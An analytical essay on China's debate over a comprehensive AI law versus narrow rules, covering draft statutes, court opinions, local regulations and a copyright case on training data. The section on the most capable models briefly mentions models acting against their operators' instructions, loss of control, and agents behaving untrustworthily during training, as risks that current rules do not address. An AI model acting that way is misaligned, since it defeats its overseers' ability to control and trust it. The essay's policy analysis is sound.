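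Advocates also hope a law would increase China's influence abroad. Zhang described competition over AI as partly a contest of "soft power" in the rule of law, and Xu and Zhang Limei thought fair and inclusive rules could give China a stronger voice in global governance. The Model Law's team planned to translate version 2.0 into English, French and Spanish, according to Global Times. Influence abroad seems the weakest reason to hurry. A draft can circulate abroad without becoming law, and China ratified the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization in November 2026 without having an AI statute. Other countries are also unlikely to copy some provisions, such as the Model Law's requirement that AI uphold "socialist core values".

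A more general objection is that a comprehensive law might contain few binding rules. Zhi told *Legal Daily* that a law trying to cover everything risks falling back on empty principles. Some supporters expect a fairly general text. Cheng thought the law should be "coarse rather than fine", with details left to rules for particular industries. Zheng Zhifeng, another co-author of the Scholars' Draft, wrote in the same collection that the law should postpone unsettled questions such as data ownership.

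Dai Xin, a law professor at Peking University, told *Legal Daily* that legislation should concentrate on who decides what, and by what procedure. A short framework law that settled those questions and set fines and liability rules would still bind both companies and agencies, even if it left technical standards for later. But it would not give companies the certainty that Wang Jun promised, at least until regulators filled in the details. Supporters can fairly argue that China could pass a framework law soon, or that a law would tell companies exactly what to do, but it would be hard for one law to do both.

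Zhang comes closest to having changed her position. She led the writing of a complete statute in 2024, but in her 2025 essays she defended the government's turn to narrower rules first. Her view has changed more on timing than on the goal, and it is now close to Zhi's. Zhou Hui's team has softened its proposals since 2023 by exempting small services from registration, but it has kept publishing new versions of one comprehensive law.

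## The case for narrow rules first, and how those rules have worked

Scholars have drafted general laws, while ministries, courts and cities have made narrower rules. Several Chinese experts think the narrower rules should come first. Some want to wait before passing a comprehensive law, and others doubt that China should ever pass one like the EU's.

### The arguments for waiting

Zhi Zhenfeng gives the fullest defence of the staged approach. He told *Legal Daily* that narrow rules have already dealt with specific problems, such as the misuse of facial recognition, and that industries differ too much for one law to fit them precisely. Meanwhile, the drafters of a national law can learn what works from court cases and local experiments. In his view, the right time for that law depends on how well legislators understand AI's development, its use in industry, and the performance of existing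 rules and regulators.

These conditions are sensible, but Zhi did not say how much understanding is enough or who should judge it. A technology that keeps changing might never meet the first condition. His list of priorities for the next three to five years included liability rules and the lawful use of training data, but not a general law.

Dai Xin, whom the newspaper interviewed with Zhi, also praised the current approach, because regulators could reuse tools they had built for social media, online games and e-commerce. But he also wants a framework law that would assign decisions to institutions and direct the whole industry's attention to certain social values and interests. China would not have to wait long for this law, because legislators could write both parts without predicting what the next models will do.

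Ding Xiaodong, a law professor at Renmin University, argued in *人工智能风险的法律规制* (2024) that the EU's AI Act has rigid and unscientific risk grades because it tries to regulate all AI risks in one way. He would instead regulate companies that use AI, and products that contain it, under the rules of each industry. Companies that build AI systems would mostly regulate themselves, except on national security and major public safety. If a private company's AI did harm, the victims could sue. Delaying a uniform law would not answer Ding's objection, because the law would still suit varied uses poorly, but a general law that left the details to each industry might answer it.

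Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University, is more concerned about speed. In an interview published by the university, *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), he said that AI changes too quickly for a hurried law to keep up. He cited the EU, which in 2025 proposed loosening its rules on training data, as a warning, and predicted that later changes to the AI Act would be "extremely difficult".

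The EU's experience only partly supports him. The EU did pass rules that it soon wanted to relax, but it also began changing them fairly quickly. By the end of May 2026, its negotiators had provisionally agreed to simplify the Act, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (May 2026). The Act had been in force for less than two years.

Narrow rules are faster to make. The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on AI companions and other human-like services in December 2025, and the final version took effect in July 2026. The comprehensive AI law still has no official draft.

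Wang Hongyu is closer to the decision than any of these scholars. He heads a division in the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, which works for the NPCSC. His article in the journal *Studies on Intelligent Society* expands on a speech he gave in 2024. MLex reported that he signalled some new priorities but kept to earlier policy thinking, and called this a "tailored approach". That phrase sounds closer to Zhi and Ding's position than to that of the supporters of a single statute. But a division chief's article is not the NPCSC's position, and three weeks after MLex's report the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive" legislation.

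One can also oppose strict rules and still want a law. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, warned that people who call for early, strict and across-the-board regulation often treat all AI as alike and base rules on anxiety. The essay traced many risks to a mismatch between a system's power and its intelligence. Zhejiang University's draft is a complete statute based on much the same reasoning.

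### The Collingridge dilemma

In *Procuratorate Daily*'s *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), several experts raised the "Collingridge dilemma," which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, governments can easily change its course, but they can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so widespread that it is very hard to control.

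Those who prefer to wait can point out that a law written in 2023 would have dealt mainly with chatbots and might not have suited the AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that came later. Those who want a law now can reply that companies are already building products and habits around AI, which become harder to change with each year of delay.

The choice depends on which mistake would be easier to correct, and that varies from problem to problem. Legislators can take years to amend a bad statute. They first amended the Cybersecurity Law more than eight years after it took effect. Ministries can fix a narrow rule sooner, which favours narrow rules when the likely harm is modest or a court can compensate the victims. But the case for acting early is much stronger if a single failure could kill many people, because learning from it afterwards would be too late. Angela Zhang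 (2024), a legal scholar who studies Chinese regulation, warned that although China's leniency might give its AI companies a short-term advantage, rules could lag behind the technology, leading to accidents or even disasters.

### Four kinds of narrow rule

The table compares four instruments that China has used, or is preparing, in the absence of a general law.

| Instrument | Status | Who enforces it | Main limit |
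|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | The Cyberspace Administration and six other national bodies | Cover only services offered to the public in mainland China |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | Mainly the Cyberspace Administration, with the industry ministry and the police | Sets no specific duties for AI companies |
| Supreme People's Court opinions | Issued in September 2026 | Judges, when someone brings a case | Cannot create rights or duties that the law lacks |
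| Local AI regulations | Two in force since 2022; most others still drafts in October 2026 | Local governments | Apply only locally and cannot change basic civil law |

The generative AI measures require providers of services that could influence public opinion to carry out a safety assessment and file with the regulator before launch. Nearly 800 models had completed this process by the spring of 2026, according to Yao. The measures also show how quickly ministries can change course. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, described the April 2023 draft as extremely restrictive and the July version as a sudden turn towards innovation. The agencies have been slower to revise the measures since then. The measures are still officially "interim", and Yao thinks it is worth discussing whether the filing system needs reform.

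Regulators enforce their AI rules. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign, the Cyberspace Administration dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to Merits & Tree's July 2026 digest. These figures don't show whether AI products have become safer.

Another narrow rule has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and there is a little evidence that it has had results. *Procuratorate Daily* reported that a university team found people's readiness to question content of unknown origin had risen by nearly 40 percent. In one case, hidden labels also helped investigators trace a fake news story in 12 hours, compared with an earlier average of 72. But many short videos and live streams still carried no label.

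The Cybersecurity Law's AI article is the first in a national statute, as Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* pointed out. It commits the state to supporting AI research and infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it does not require companies to do anything in particular and carries no fine of its own. Zhi was therefore too generous in calling it a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI, as were Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) in writing in *Who Governs the Machine?* that the amendment added "dedicated AI compliance provisions". The article's main value may be as a statutory basis for stricter rules later.

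The Supreme People's Court's 24-article opinions do more for people whom AI has already harmed. The court based them on existing statutes because China had no AI law, according to its announcement (2026). A provider is liable for AI-generated falsehoods that damage someone's reputation if it fails to act promptly after the victim complains. According to *Beijing News*'s *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026), Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explained that providers cannot foresee every prompt or check every output, but can act once they know of a problem. Victims of faked sexual images can also ask a court to order users and AI companies to stop the harm without waiting for a lawsuit to end.

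These are practical gains, though the opinions tend to be lenient. Shen Weixing told CCTV News that the most controversial question during drafting was whether the rules would hold back technology and industry.

Local governments are trying the newest ideas. By mid-October 2026, drafts for Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached their first review, according to *Liaowang*'s *AI立法地方探路* (2026). Guangzhou's was about to have its third, while Hangzhou and Guangdong province had finished collecting public comments. The drafts include:

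- a duty in Jiangsu to explain, on request, algorithmic decisions that may affect people's interests in fields such as health care, finance and justice;
- measures in Hangzhou to stop employers from using AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs;
- limited trials in Nanjing and Hangzhou of new technologies whose risks are uncertain;
- support in Guangdong and Hangzhou for the "token economy", named after the units in which companies measure and price AI use.

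Zhang Linghan told the magazine that local legislation was a way to explore approaches for national law, and that its effects were worth watching. But most of these experiments have not begun, so national legislators would have to wait several years to learn much from them. Shenzhen and Shanghai, however, have had AI regulations since 2022. When Shenzhen's legislature reviewed how its regulation was working, it found that officials sometimes put more effort into announcing uses for AI than into putting them into practice. National legislators can learn from this about promoting an industry, but not much about controlling risk.

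### A copyright dispute over training data

Suppose a novelist discovers that a company copied her books without permission to train a language model, and she sues.

The 2023 measures forbid AI providers to infringe intellectual property rights when they train models, but they don't specify whether training on a book without permission is an infringement, which is what the court has to decide in her case. They are also only a departmental rule. Zeng Lin, a lawyer, told *Procuratorate Daily* that judges can use the measures to explain how much care a company should have taken, but not as the direct legal basis for finding that it infringed copyright.

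The judge therefore has to turn to the Copyright Law. The company copied the books onto its servers to train the model. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, think courts may well treat this as a breach of an author's right to control copying. The company could claim fair use, but the Copyright Law lists specific exceptions, and none of them mentions AI training. A ministry cannot add to the list, because that takes a law or an administrative regulation.

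The Supreme People's Court has not settled the matter either. Li Jian, who heads its intellectual property division, said views differed so widely during drafting that the court's opinions omit both this question and whether AI-generated content can have copyright, according to *China Youth Daily*'s *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026).

Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026) summarised the court's commentary, which gives both sides of the debate over training AI on copyrighted works. One side compared training to human learning and said that developers could not realistically get permission from so many scattered authors. The other replied that models sometimes reproduce the works they learned from or generate content that competes with them. It also thought that commercial and non-commercial training might need different treatment, and that the existing exceptions did not cover training.

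The opinions do change the evidence each party must produce. The author has to show that the model generated the disputed passages and that they are substantially similar to her novels. If the developer denies infringement, it must provide evidence about its training data and how it trained the model. If it withholds records without good reason, the court may accept the author's claim that those records would count against the developer. The developer also can't escape liability by pointing out that a machine wrote the passages.

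This helps authors, who can rarely see what is in a company's training data. But if the model never produces anything like her novels, the author still faces the question the court avoided, and judges in different cities could answer it differently. The court plans to guide judges through reference cases and answers to their queries before it makes a rule, according to *People's Court Daily*'s *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026).

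The court was bolder about personal information. Companies may generally train models on lawfully public information, within reasonable limits, unless the person it concerns has explicitly refused. They need consent if the use would significantly affect that person. The court could build on an existing provision about public information in the Personal Information Protection Law, but the Copyright Law had nothing similar on training.

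The Scholars' Draft of a comprehensive AI law contains a provision that would settle the novelist's case. But legislators could also settle it by amending the Copyright Law, or the State Council could add an exception by regulation.

### What the rules require of the most capable models

The most capable AI models could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, or by acting against their operators' instructions. *People's Court Daily*'s *以人为本智能向善* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping said at the 2026 World AI Conference that measures to prevent loss of control must improve in good time as AI advances. None of the four instruments has requirements specifically for such models.

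The generative AI measures set no threshold for capability or computing power, so a powerful chatbot goes through the same assessment and filing before release as a weaker one. The national standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, mainly prohibited content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. It does not single out hacking ability, weapons design or loss of control. A company that passes the assessment has shown that its model usually avoids forbidden answers, but it may have learned little about what the model could do if misused.

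Internal use is a larger gap, because the measures do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could train a very capable model and use it internally to write code or run experiments without filing anything under the measures.

The other instruments do not close this gap. The Cybersecurity Law's AI article does not require companies to do any testing, and courts mostly act after harm has occurred. The local drafts mainly grade risk by how people use a system, not by what it can do. *Liaowang* linked the need for explainable AI to recent reports of agents behaving in untrustworthy ways during training. But Jiangsu's draft requires explanations only for decisions that may affect individual rights or the public interest, so it would not require developers to investigate or report such behaviour.

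Ethics review comes closest, because it covers research as well as finished products. Under rules from 2023, institutions must review certain AI projects, and outside experts must review a short list of them again, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. Ten national bodies issued more detailed trial measures for AI in the spring of 2026. Ethics review could catch some dangerous projects, but the institution's own committee usually judges them first, and the 2023 list does not set a capability level at which work must stop.

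This is the weakest part of the case for narrow rules as they stand. Even Ding would not leave major public safety issues to self-regulation. But the gap does not prove that China needs a comprehensive law. The scholars' drafts don't specify which dangerous capabilities should block a release either. The State Council could issue a regulation for only the most capable models, requiring testing before internal use and a licence for release.

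### Gaps for national law, and the option of amending existing laws

The experts and local officials whom *Liaowang* interviewed saw limits to local rules and wanted national law to cover liability, citizens' rights, problems that cross regional borders, and international rules. They thought the law should state that AI has no legal personality, so that people always bear responsibility, and should divide that responsibility among those who provide, deploy and use a system. They also wanted national rules on intellectual property in training data and AI-generated material.

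*中国人工智能治理体系构建的需求、经验与路径*, an article in a Beihang University journal, argued more generally that China's mixture of policy documents and sector-specific laws had left its AI rules fragmented and slow to respond. The charge of fragmentation is fair, but ministries have often responded quickly, as they did with generative AI and AI companions. They have been slower on questions that need a higher-level law, such as copyright and liability.

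National AI legislation could also be spread across several laws instead of a single statute. Li Xueyao, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told *Procuratorate Daily* that China should pursue its goals for AI mainly within existing branches of law, with legislators continually making, amending, repealing and interpreting provisions as problems appeared. Liu Yanhong, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, thought a unified law would not suit such a fast-moving field, but that scattered laws could not control risk systematically. She wanted a "coordinated" model that combined flexibility with a coherent system.

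Li Xueyao's approach could fill most of the gaps on *Liaowang*'s list. Legislators could amend the Copyright Law to settle the training-data question, the Civil Code to change who must prove fault, and the Personal Information Protection Law to strengthen the right to an explanation. They would not need a new statute to deny AI legal personality, because the Civil Code does not currently grant it.

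But amendments can also be slow and add little. The Cyberspace Administration published its first proposal to amend the Cybersecurity Law in September 2022. The amendment passed more than three years later, with a single general article on AI. The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law has been slow too.

Separate amendments also make it harder to keep the law consistent. The Copyright Law, the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law would each need to distinguish developers from providers and users, and different drafters might define these roles differently. A short general statute could define them once and specify which regulator has the final word when regulators' powers overlap. Li Shiliang, an NPC delegate who heads Sichuan's lawyers' association, wants China to keep gathering experience and legislate steadily, but he also told *Procuratorate Daily* that a comprehensive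 law will be necessary in the long run.
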